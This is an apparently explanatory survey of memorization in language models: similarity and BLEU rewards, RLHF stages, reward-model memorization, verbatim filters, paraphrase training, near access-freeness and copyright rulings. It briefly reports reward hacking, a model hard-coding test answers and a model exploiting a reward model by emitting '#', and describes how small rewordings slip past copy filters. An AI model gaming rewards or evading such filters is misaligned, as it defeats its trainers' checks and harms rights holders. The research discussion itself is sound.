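Better tests help. A second list that ends in a different number would expose the hard-coded answer, and a developer can hide some tests from the model. *Nemotron-Cascade* removed contest problems whose tests covered too few unusual cases, partly to avoid rewarding incorrect programs. When a developer combines rewards, Masud and colleagues advise making the reward conditional on test results, so that a high similarity score cannot compensate for a failed test.

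### Did the model remember the patch?

The real patches in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, so a model may have memorized them during training. If so, it can reproduce a patch without working out the cause of the bug. That answer would get a perfect patch similarity score of 1 and pass the project's tests.

Wei and colleagues excluded every project in SWE-bench from their reinforcement learning data. This kept the model from learning the benchmark's patches at that stage, but Llama 3 may have learned some of them earlier. It may also have learned some of the patches used as training targets, which were public between 2015 and August 2024. If one of the 16 sampled answers reproduces a memorized patch, it gets the highest reward in its group, and training makes it more probable.

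Wei and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues, and *Nemotron-Cascade* did not measure whether rewarding patch similarity increases recall. Zeng and colleagues report that supervised training on their full dataset led to memorization and less varied patches, but supervised training imitates the target directly. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) comes closer because it rewards a model for reproducing the true continuation of a text, to find out whether the text was in its training data. However, it does not study patches, and its rewards are meant to bring out remembered text.

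One way to test for recall is to compare a model's accuracy on bugs fixed before and after its training data ends. To guard against recall, *Nemotron-Cascade* reports accuracy only on contest problems released after its August 2024 cutoff. SWE-bench dates from 2023, so it has no issues newer than that cutoff.

*SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) recounts that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Such tests can make the effect of prior exposure worse. If a test requires a detail that the issue never mentions, such as the exact wording of an error message, a model that remembers the real patch can pass while a model that fixes the bug independently fails.

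Sometimes the issue contains part of the solution. Zeng and colleagues show an example from xarray, a Python library for working with arrays. Its `sum` function raised an error when a user set a minimum number of valid values and summed over more than one dimension. The person who reported the error suggested replacing `mask.shape[axis]` with `np.take(a.shape, axis).prod()`. The model received five patches as earlier attempts. All five used this calculation with only a small change, and all were wrong because they kept the check that raised the error. The model's next patch kept the suggested calculation and removed the check.

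A similarity reward would probably have given the five failed patches partial credit for the suggested line, if the real patch contains something like it. Comparing older and newer issues would not detect this copying, because the line comes from the issue and not from the model's memory. A researcher could instead delete the suggestion from the issue and check whether the model still finds the fix.

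## Memorized training data under similarity rewards and preference training

A model can earn a similarity reward by remembering the target, as may have happened in SWE-RL. Training with such a reward might teach the model to memorize its targets, lead it to use text it had already memorized, or only improve its answers. To find out which of these happens, researchers first need to know whether a matching output comes from memory.

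### When a match is evidence of memory

Researchers usually test for memorization by extraction. They split a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, give the model the prefix, and check whether it produces the suffix. If it does, they call the passage extractable.

A model's output can also match training text without memorization. Given "Engineers expect repairs to take six", a model may well add "weeks" without having trained on a story about the Mill Lane footbridge. The prompt can also supply the text. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked a model to repeat passages, and it repeated training passages and unfamiliar ones equally often. They also tried a published method that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a chosen sentence. With Llama 2 13B, the search worked as well for a remark the basketball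 player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training, as it did for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky.

Longer matches are better evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from later articles. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, set using the later articles, was 1.84%, about 24% of the reproduction rate. With 50-token suffixes, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Short suffixes therefore show more apparent memorization, but a large part of it is ordinary predictability.

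A model has counterfactually memorized a passage if it reproduces the passage and an otherwise identical model trained without the passage does not. Training a new model for every passage would take far too much compute, so researchers usually use one control model for many passages, often an earlier version of the model being tested.

### How much of a book a model can recall

A reward can surface only what a model already holds, and for books that varies enormously. An earlier study, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, covered 200 books and 14 models. It moved through each book about ten characters at a time, taking a 50-token prefix and the 50-token suffix after it. The probability that a model reproduces the whole suffix is

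p = P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(token 50)

where each probability takes the prefix and the earlier tokens as given. If every token has a probability of 0.9, p is only 0.5%. If every token has a probability of 0.99, p is 61%. The researchers counted a suffix as extracted when p was at least 0.1%.

The table gives the share of each book's text, measured in characters, that lies inside at least one suffix above a given probability. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over the use of his books.

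| Model | Book | p ≥ 1% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All three models had trained on both books. Llama 3.1 70B memorized the first so thoroughly that the researchers could generate a nearly perfect copy from its opening words. Yet the model's extraction rate was only about 0.6% across random passages from the collection that contains these books, so a model can memorize a book almost entirely even when its average extraction rate is low.

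Chance does not explain these results. When the researchers tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models were trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold. In one of those books, all other suffixes had probabilities below 10⁻¹⁵.

These probabilities matter for reinforcement learning because GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model samples. If a model samples 16 answers, as in SWE-RL, and each answer has a 25% chance of reproducing a passage, at least one will contain it 99% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁶). If the chance is 0.1% per answer, at least one will contain it 1.6% of the time.

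Models rarely reproduce some of the text they have memorized. Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author and found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of it would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. They use the term "extractable memorization" only for text that the model both assigns more probability than comparable unseen text and would produce in a realistic number of attempts. A reward for exact matches would almost never reinforce the rest of the memorized text, though a reward that gives partial credit might.

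### Rewarding overlap with the true continuation

Yin, Morris and colleagues tried this in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*. They gave a model the first part of a text and used GRPO to reward continuations that shared words and word sequences with the real one. To limit how much the model could learn from the reward, they compared each continuation with the real one and seven from other texts, and rewarded the best match. In the version shown below, the real continuation also counted for more if the model's probabilities suggested the text had been in its training data.

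The table compares plain sampling with sampling after this training. The first two measures are averages over 32 samples for each text from the model's training data. The longest common subsequence, which ROUGE-L is based on, is the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts. Coverage is the share of sequences of three or more tokens in the real continuation that the output reproduces. Separation is the chance that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, so 50% is no better than guessing.

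| Texts | Longest common subsequence | Coverage | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma3 (research papers) | 35 → 60 | 2.4% → 5.0% | 81.5% → 92.4% |
| BookMIA (books) | 46 → 54 | 1.5% → 2.4% | 73.6% → 78.4% |
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | 42 → 33 | 7.6% → 6.0% | 54.3% → 60.6% |
| Olympia Math (solutions) | 34 → 59 | 5.0% → 10.9% | 59.5% → 70.5% |

The separation scores are the best evidence that the models had memorized text that plain sampling did not reveal. The gap widened between how easily the models reproduced texts from inside and outside the training data. If the reward had only taught the models new text, both kinds should have become easier to reproduce at a similar rate. The gap also widened in a simpler version that did not weight the real continuation by its estimated chance of being training data. That version reached 91.8% on Dolma3 and 67.1% on Olympia Math. On competition problems,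 separation improved during reinforcement learning but fell during supervised training.

The Dolma3 result is hard to interpret because its training papers date from before May 2023 and the outside papers from 2025 or later, so differences in subject and style may help to separate them. Olympia Math is a cleaner test because the researchers divided its problems at random and fine-tuned the model on one group. However, a model may recall such recent training more easily than text from its original training. WikiMIA reduces the difference in dates by pairing versions of the same articles, and the reward helped least there. Both measures of recovered text fell, even though the outputs shared more individual words with the real continuations. Yin and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between measures of similarity.

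The model reproduced very little of the text. On Dolma3, the continuations could run to about 1,000 tokens, and even unrelated English texts of that length share many common words in the same order. An average output still lacked about 95% of the real continuations' token sequences. Coverage in the best of the 32 samples rose only from 8.1% to 9.5%, which suggests that training mainly made the model produce its better guesses more often.

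Some of the gain may come from the sampling temperature. Yin and colleagues used 0.7 for the trained models and 1.0 for plain sampling. A lower temperature favors more probable tokens, which could raise the average overlap without any change in memorization. The experiment supports the idea that similarity rewards can surface traces of training data, but it does not show them recovering whole passages. SWE-RL's reward might behave differently because it compared each patch only with the real one, without decoys.

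### A BLEU reward without loss of quality

Rewarding similarity can also produce better answers to new questions. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model with GRPO, rewarding answers for their BLEU similarity to a target answer. They used 5,000 instructions for which the original model's answers had especially low BLEU scores. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on the same instructions, either with a learned reward model or by imitating the target answers. The table shows average scores on four tests of how well models follow instructions.

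| Model | Before | Imitation | Learned reward model | BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

The BLEU reward came close to the learned reward model on two of the three models and trailed by 2.4 points on the third. It did not noticeably harm performance on creative tasks, where the larger Qwen model scored 66.7 with BLEU and 67.2 with the learned reward. On two of three sets of factual questions, its answers were also more accurate by an automatic measure. Two annotators, both co-authors who had not seen the outputs before, compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each. They rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

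One reason for the good results is that BLEU scores match human preferences more often than BLEU's reputation suggests. Chang and colleagues tested this on pairs of chatbot answers that users had already judged. With five target answers for comparison, the answer with the higher BLEU score was the users' choice 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the reward model used in training and 65.1% for always picking the longer answer. A target with the right facts and format gives a model useful guidance even if the model never matches its wording.

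Copying the input also helped less with these instructions than it does in code repair, because a request for a story does not resemble the target story. The researchers went through the 5,000 instructions only once, so the model had little opportunity to learn particular targets.

After BLEU training, 27.1% of the larger Qwen model's answers and 51.6% of the smaller one's began with "Certainly!" Fewer than 1% of the target answers contain the word, so the models did not learn the habit from them. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency left over from the models' original training. Models trained with the learned reward developed a habit of opening with "Sure!"

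None of these results measures memorization. Recall of the training targets doesn't easily explain the gains on new instructions, but the models might still have recalled some targets when answering the training instructions. Extraction tests before and after BLEU training would show whether they did.

### Memorization at each stage of preference training

Preference training can involve three sets of data, and the risk of memorization differs greatly among them. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of the task, then train a reward model on people's choices, and finally use reinforcement learning. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) at Google tested each stage by adding the same kind of data at different points. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

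The researchers used synthetic Python programs to control what the models were trained on. In about 3,500 programs, the target was a random line of code. In another set, it was often an invented file path containing a person's name, which stood in for private information. The researchers counted a target as memorized if the model's output was within a 10% edit distance of it and a control model's output was not. They removed very short targets, which a model could guess, and targets that closely resembled the prompt, which a model could copy from its input.

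| How the data entered training | Model | Code lines memorized | File paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward-model training, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference learning | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

In a separate test, models memorized fewer than 0.5% of the prompts used for reinforcement learning, even after 70 passes through them.

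The large gap for code lines may exist because direct preference learning trains the model on the text of the answers, while reward-model training data reach the final model only as scores on answers it writes itself. A score carries little information about the wording of a preferred answer, and it can reinforce that wording only if the model happens to write something similar. For direct preference learning, Pappu and colleagues tested identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. They did not test DPO, which may carry a similar risk.

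The comparison is not exact because the researchers ran IPO on Gemma and the other stages on Gemini Nano. It is also unclear why IPO memorized almost none of the file paths when direct fine-tuning reproduced half of them. When the researchers repeated the reward-model and reinforcement-learning tests with larger models and other data, including ordinary text, memorization stayed low.

A similarity reward probably carries more information about the target text than a learned preference score does. Each additional matching phrase can raise the reward, so it guides the model toward one particular text. But the reward still scores only what the model writes, whereas imitation training gives the model the text itself.

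Some developers want this kind of recall. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) uses DPO to steer a model toward quoting its pre-training data.

Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably erase what a model memorized during fine-tuning. Gemini Nano had memorized 319 of the code lines after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, it still had 43% to 47% of those memorized at all three strengths of the KL penalty. The penalty's strength mattered much more for file paths. The fine-tuned model reproduced them in 54.8% of its outputs, and reinforcement learning left that rate unchanged with the strongest penalty but reduced it to 12.6% with the weakest.

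With a weak penalty, the model in the reward-model experiment learned to answer every prompt with a single "#", which begins a comment in Python. Comments made up 40% to 50% of the lines in the synthetic programs, and the researchers had labeled every target line as good, so the reward model had probably learned to score comments highly. The model exploited that preference without reproducing any particular program.

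*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that later fine-tuning can bring back recall of memorized data that earlier training had suppressed.

### What reward models memorize

The "#" example suggests that a reward model can pass on a bias even when it passes on almost no text. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such biases in reward models trained on two collections of human preferences. They trained the same small model on 25 different subsets of each collection. Every pair of answers was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five, so they could calculate

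memorization = P(correct ranking, pair in training) − P(correct ranking, pair held out)

If the models rank a pair correctly with an average probability of 0.95 when trained on it and 0.60 when not, the pair's memorization score is 0.35.

Ideally, a reward model would learn general rules for the easy pairs and memorize the difficult exceptions. Verhoeven and colleagues found that a large gap in how much people liked the two answers strongly predicted memorization. A reward model can reduce its training loss by becoming ever more confident about such pairs, but this did little to improve its rankings of new pairs.

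The reward models also memorized details of how researchers had assembled the data. In one collection, where the answers came from 21 language models, the best predictor of memorization was which model had written each answer. In the other collection, the reward models did worse on unseen choices by less-educated participants. Nearly all of those participants had joined in a second round of recruitment, and the researchers suspect that the reward models had memorized features of that round.

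The reward models scored unfamiliar answers by simple cues, especially length and whether the answer complied with the request. They ranked pairs well when people preferred the longer answer, but had to memorize many cases where people preferred a short one. Refusals followed a similar pattern.

During reinforcement learning, a model writes new answers, so the reward model mostly scores text it was not trained on. Those scores depend more on the simple cues the reward model learned than on the exceptions it memorized. This could explain why such training often makes answers longer, but Verhoeven and colleagues did not test this by training a language model on their rewards. Their explanations are also based on correlations, and the memorization scores for individual pairs are noisy because each pair has only five held-out results.

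### Recalled code that looks new

Text comparisons miss some recall because two programs can do the same thing with different code. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model had kept the logic of a training function but rewritten its code. They gave each model a function's opening line and the code before it, then used a coding agent to run the original function and the model's version on about ten inputs.

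They counted a function as functionally memorized if it met three conditions:

- The model's version matched the original's behavior on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Its BLEU similarity to the original was below 0.75.
- A reference model, usually an earlier version that had not yet trained on that data, did not reproduce the behavior.

One training function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo-3-32B wrote a function with the same values but a different structure, and it matched the original's output on 80% of the inputs. Its BLEU similarity to the original was only 0.26, so it would have counted as new in a text comparison. The reference model's function matched on none of the inputs.

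Across four models and five programming languages, between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. For comparison, the models had counterfactually memorized 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions nearly word for word. The two tests mostly found different functions. For OLMo-3-32B, text matching missed 92.2% of the functions identified by running the code. Of the functions that text matching did identify, 66.9% did not behave like the originals, often because they shared only standard code or comments with them.

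These rates do not apply to code in general, since the researchers had selected functions with distinctive logic. The reference models are also imperfect controls, because the later models had trained on much more than the tested functions. Some of the later models may have reproduced a function's behavior because they were better at programming in general. The strict selection of functions makes this explanation less likely for arbitrary values such as those in the city example.

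Repetition seems to encourage this kind of recall. In OLMo-3-32B's Python training data, the functions that the model reproduced only in behavior had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning and fewer than one in wording. Functions it did not reproduce had an average of 14 near-duplicates in meaning. Near-verbatim recall was associated with repeated wording.

For code rewards, this means a low similarity score does not rule out memorization. A test-based reward could give the rewritten city function full credit, since the tests check its behavior and not where the logic came from. Meeus and colleagues did not study whether reinforcement learning makes such recall more common. Finding functional matches by running the code took two to five minutes per function on average. A language model judge caught 68% of those matches and wrongly flagged 1% of the other functions, so using one would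 make it much faster to compare recall before and after reinforcement learning.

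## Penalizing or blocking verbatim output

To make a model recite less text, developers can block matching text with a filter as the model generates it, or train the model further to make such text less probable. Most of these remedies compare strings of words, so they can miss recalled content that looks new, such as the rewritten city function that Meeus and colleagues found.

### Blocking word sequences while the model writes

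The simplest filter blocks any n-gram, a sequence of n tokens, that occurs in a protected collection. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes one such filter, MemFree, with n = 10. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a 10-token sequence from the training data. If so, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

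MemFree stores the sequences in a Bloom filter to make these checks fast. This compact table never misses a stored sequence, but about 1% of the time it wrongly flags one that isn't stored. The researchers stored only sequences that occur at least ten times in the training data, because models are most likely to memorize repeated text. For an 800-gigabyte collection, this shrank the filter from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6.

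The largest GPT-Neo model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 test passages word for word without the filter and only four with it. Those four appeared too rarely in the training data to be included in the filter. But many filtered outputs still resembled the originals. Their average BLEU similarity to the true text stayed near 0.6 for all four model sizes tested. Most outputs needed fewer than five changes in 50 tokens to match the original. Sometimes the only difference was a misspelling, such as "Wildife" for "Wildlife", or a plural in place of a singular.

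Near-copies are also common without a filter. Ippolito and colleagues counted an output as approximately memorized if its BLEU score exceeded 0.75, and found up to twice as many of these as exact matches. They chose the threshold by reading examples and warn that it can both overcount and undercount.

The filter also blocks some wanted text. In a collection of US bill summaries, 88.6% of the human-written summaries contained at least one blocked sequence, such as part of the name of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974. A model using this filter might have to get the law's name wrong. A larger n would allow more such names, but it would also allow longer copies.

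### The filter in GitHub Copilot

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, looks for longer matches. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company added an option in June 2022 to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring whitespace. GitHub's current documentation says that Copilot compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories on the site. The invented Java function `last` has 41 characters, so it could produce a match that long only with the code around it.

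According to GitHub, administrators decide whether to turn on the filter, which truncates or discards matching suggestions. If they allow matches, Copilot can show where the code appears and any license it finds. This suits programmers who want to reuse standard code and credit its source.

GitHub reports that matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. The search does not cover private repositories, and it can miss recent code because GitHub refreshes the index only every few months.

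In 2022, GitHub said that the filter also checked for near matches. But Ippolito and colleagues found that some near-copies that differed in capitalization, spacing or spelling still passed. Changing the style of a prompt could also lead Copilot to reproduce memorized code in a form the filter missed. The filter may have improved since then.

### A one-word change and a paraphrase

The first sentence of the bridge story shows how little has to change to pass a string test:

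> The council closed the Mill Lane footbridge on Tuesday after an inspection found corrosion in two supports.

Replacing "after" with "when" splits the copied text into runs of nine and seven words, so a filter for ten-word sequences accepts it. A paraphrase can keep every fact with much less shared wording:

> On Tuesday the council shut the Mill Lane footbridge when inspectors discovered that two of its supports had corroded.

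| Output | Longest shared run | Coverage | Density | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 17 words | 1.00 | 17.0 | 1.00 |
| "After" changed to "when" | 9 words | 0.94 | 7.6 | 0.83 |
| Paraphrase | 4 words | 0.53 | 1.4 | 0.18 |

Coverage, density and BLEU all reveal the copy with one word changed, which has a BLEU score above the 0.75 threshold. None of them identifies the paraphrase as a restatement of the same facts. A developer could lower the thresholds, but this would flag more independent reports of the closure, because they would share names and common words.

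Copyright protects an author's original expression but not facts or ideas. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026) explains that a mostly factual work, such as a news article, has "thin" protection, which covers only literal or nearly identical copying. A novel has "thick" protection, which can extend to its characters, their relationships and the structure of the story, so even a substantial rewording may infringe.

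The bridge paraphrase is therefore probably harmless, but an equally close paraphrase of a scene from a novel may not be, even though both could get the same string scores. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that the legal test is substantial similarity, not identity, so near-copies can infringe too.

### Training models to prefer paraphrases

ParaPO (paraphrase preference optimization) trains a model to make memorized passages less probable than paraphrases of them. To build the training pairs, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) gave each model the first 64 tokens of a million web documents and compared the 32 tokens it generated next with the real text. They kept the 16,000 passages that the model reproduced most closely and had a larger model paraphrase them. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer each paraphrase to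 the original.

In a second version, the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) contained either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No". When it contained "Copying: Yes", the researchers reversed the pair so that the original was the preferred text. The most successful variant also mixed in ordinary preference data.

All figures in the table are percentages. The web and book columns show how often a model reproduced more than half of a passage, measured by the longest series of words in the same order. The quotation column gives the same measure for the openings of public-domain books and poems that the user asked for. The creative-writing column shows the share of 11-word sequences in new stories, poems and speeches that also occur in a large collection of training text.

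| Model | Web | Books | Creative writing | Requested quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| With ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 1.8 | 15.1 | 31.0 |
| With ParaPO | 29.5 | 0.6 | 10.2 | 12.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B, tuned to follow instructions | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| With ParaPO, "Copying: No" | 7.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| With ParaPO, "Copying: Yes" | 16.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 27.5 |

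Plain ParaPO nearly eliminated Llama's ability to quote text on request. The system-prompt version preserved that ability in Tulu, so the training had not erased the memorized text. Tulu is built on Llama-3.1-8B and already scored low on copying from books before ParaPO, so ordinary instruction training had already removed most of that copying.

The pairs work best when they contain memorized text. When the pairs used randomly chosen passages, Llama's book score fell only to 12.6%. Training on the paraphrases without the originals for comparison lowered it to 11.8%.

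The effect on the models' abilities varied. Llama's scores fell from 64.0 to 61.2 on a knowledge test, from 58.0 to 53.5 in mathematics and from 63.3 to 59.8 in reasoning. Qwen lost about a point on knowledge but improved on the other two. Tulu's results depended on the system prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, its score fell from 32.8 to 23.9 with "Copying: No" but was 34.8 with "Copying: Yes".

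ParaPO mostly shortens copied runs. In Llama's stories, the share of matching 11-word sequences fell from 17.3% to 14.0%, but the share of matching five-word sequences barely changed, from 99.0% to 98.4%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learns to depart from a memorized text after reproducing a long stretch of it. They acknowledge that ParaPO doesn't target copying characters or events in new words.

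In the *CopyShield* benchmark, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested DPO with refusals in place of paraphrases. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on five public-domain novels until it could recite parts of them, then used DPO to favor a refusal over a copied passage, while still favoring answers to factual questions. The average share of a passage that the model reproduced verbatim fell from 26.3% to 0.2%, but 58% of its answers to factual questions became repetitive loops. For Mistral-7B, 10% to 14% of these answers did, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

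They also trained a classifier to detect likely copying from the model's internal activity and refuse the request before the model wrote anything. This lowered verbatim copying to 2.9%, but the classifier blocked 84% of requests to describe events in the novels. The copy penalty that Pham and colleagues tried in reinforcement learning also led to many refusals.

Alshehyari and colleagues compared embeddings of the answer and the original passage, which can reveal copying even when the two share few words. They set the similarity threshold at 0.625, which passages from unrelated books almost never reach. But an answer about *Dracula* may exceed the threshold just because it discusses the same events, so the test detects shared content without showing whether the model copied protected expression. The researchers call it a screening rule, not a legal judgment.

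### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare probabilities instead of words. Their standard, near access-freeness, asks how much more likely a model is to produce a copy than a "safe" model that never trained on the work. In its strictest form, a model meets the standard with a limit of k bits if, for every prompt and protected work,

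P(copy) ≤ 2ᵏ × P_safe(copy)

If the safe model would produce a copy by chance with probability 10⁻¹², a limit of 10 bits keeps the risk of copying below about one in a billion, while a limit of 30 bits lets it rise to about one in a thousand.

The standard limits copying from training data, not from the input. If a user pastes in a passage and asks the model to repeat it, the safe model would copy it too, so the bound allows it. A retrieval system could therefore meet the standard and still quote the passages it retrieves at length.

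One way to build such a model is to split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For every possible output, a program takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to one. In this invented example, each model has memorized one passage:

| Output | First model | Second model | Lower probability | After rescaling |
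|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 0.5 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Passage B | 10⁻¹² | 0.5 | 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| All other text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Almost 1 |

The lower probabilities add up to about 0.5, so rescaling doubles them, which corresponds to k = 1. Each original model recites a passage half the time, but the combined model almost never does.

The method depends on keeping each work in one half of the training data. If documents in the other half quote a passage from that work, both models may memorize it. If both then assign the passage a probability of 0.5, so does the combined model. Vyas and colleagues suggest removing duplicates or grouping related works, and they extend the method to works that appear several times. Critics doubt that developers can find all the shared material in the huge datasets used to train large models.

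Cohen (2025) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that the method can still reproduce a work verbatim. Suppose a prompt describes only the ideas in passage A, and the first model always answers with that passage. The second model gives A a probability of 10⁻¹² and almost always writes something else. Only A has a nonzero probability under both models, so rescaling raises its probability from 10⁻¹² to 1. For this prompt, k is about 40, so the bound no longer rules out anything.

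The proof uses an artificial training method that looks up works by their ideas, so it shows that the guarantee has a gap but doesn't measure how often ordinary models would fail. A small fixed k for every prompt would prevent this failure, but Cohen shows that some models could still leak their training data a little at a time over many prompts.

Cohen also reports a legal objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who argue that copying a work is not excused just because one would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Elkin-Koren and colleagues object more broadly that copyright can't be reduced to a privacy-like guarantee. Cohen agrees but says that Vyas and colleagues never claimed it could.

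*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) puts a version of near access-freeness into practice by pairing a strong model with a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method mixes the two models' probabilities, staying as close to the strong model as it can within a budget that limits how far it departs from the small one. It saves unused budget for later tokens and starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks memorized.

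The researchers compared methods at settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the strong and small models. With Llama 3.1 70B as the strong model, 53% of the claims in biographies written with Anchored Decoding were supported, compared with 37% for MemFree and 9% for the small model alone. Anchored Decoding made generation about 1.1 times slower. All six copying measures are based on shared wording, so they do not test for paraphrase.

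A model can still use the saved budget to copy a short passage. Suppose the budget is half a bit per token over 200 tokens, or 100 bits in total. If the small model gives each token of a memorized passage a probability of 1/8, copying uses three bits per token. A model that has used none of its budget earlier could then copy 33 tokens at the end of its answer.

Cohen proposes a different guarantee, based on what a user would do with a model that had never trained on the work. If the user would copy by chance with probability at most β in that setting, the guarantee limits the risk with the real model. Differentially private training, which limits how much any one training item can affect the model, provides such a guarantee if no more than one item derives from each protected work. The risk is then at most about

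e^ε × β × N

where ε measures how much influence an item can have and N is the number of protected works represented in the training data. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, the multiplier is about 30 million. A user with β = 10⁻⁹ would have a risk of at most about 3%, but at β = 10⁻⁶ the bound exceeds 1 and says nothing. Cohen guesses that careful users could achieve values in this range, and considers the result mostly of theoretical interest.

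## Copyright rulings on reproduced text and images

An answer that restates the facts in a news article can earn the same faithfulness score as one that copies the article's sentences, but copyright law treats the two answers differently. Since June 2025, courts in the United States, Germany and Britain have ruled on models that may contain or repeat the works they trained on. Other cases concern systems that fetch an article and answer from it.

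### What counts as copying

Copyright lets an owner control the reproduction, or copying, of a work. According to *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), reproduction under EU law includes indirect, temporary and partial copies. A copy that a server holds for a moment while a chatbot reads a web page can therefore count as a reproduction.

Copyright protects expression but not facts, and near-copies can infringe too. US courts ask whether an output is substantially similar to the protected expression, and German courts ask whether the original's creative elements are still recognizable in the output.

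Some copying is lawful without the owner's permission. In the United States, judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose or adds something new. EU law lists specific exceptions instead of applying a general test. One exception allows copying for text and data mining, which is automated analysis to find information such as patterns and trends. It applies to works that the miner can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out.

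### Whether a model contains a copy

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could recite. The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on November 11, 2025. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court found that the lyrics were reproduced both in the model, which had memorized them, and in its answers to users.

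The judges inferred that the model contained the lyrics by comparing those in the training data with ChatGPT's outputs. They ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex, as PwC's *LG München* explains. Researchers who test for memorization similarly treat longer matches as better evidence. The court considered it enough that the lyrics could be reproduced from the model's parameters, even though these are numbers and not readable text.

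The court accepted that the mining exception covers the copying needed to assemble a training dataset, but not the training itself. It also held OpenAI, not the users who requested them, responsible for the outputs. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court reasoned that the prompts were simple and that OpenAI had trained the models on the lyrics and was responsible for their design. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* listed the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court in September 2026.

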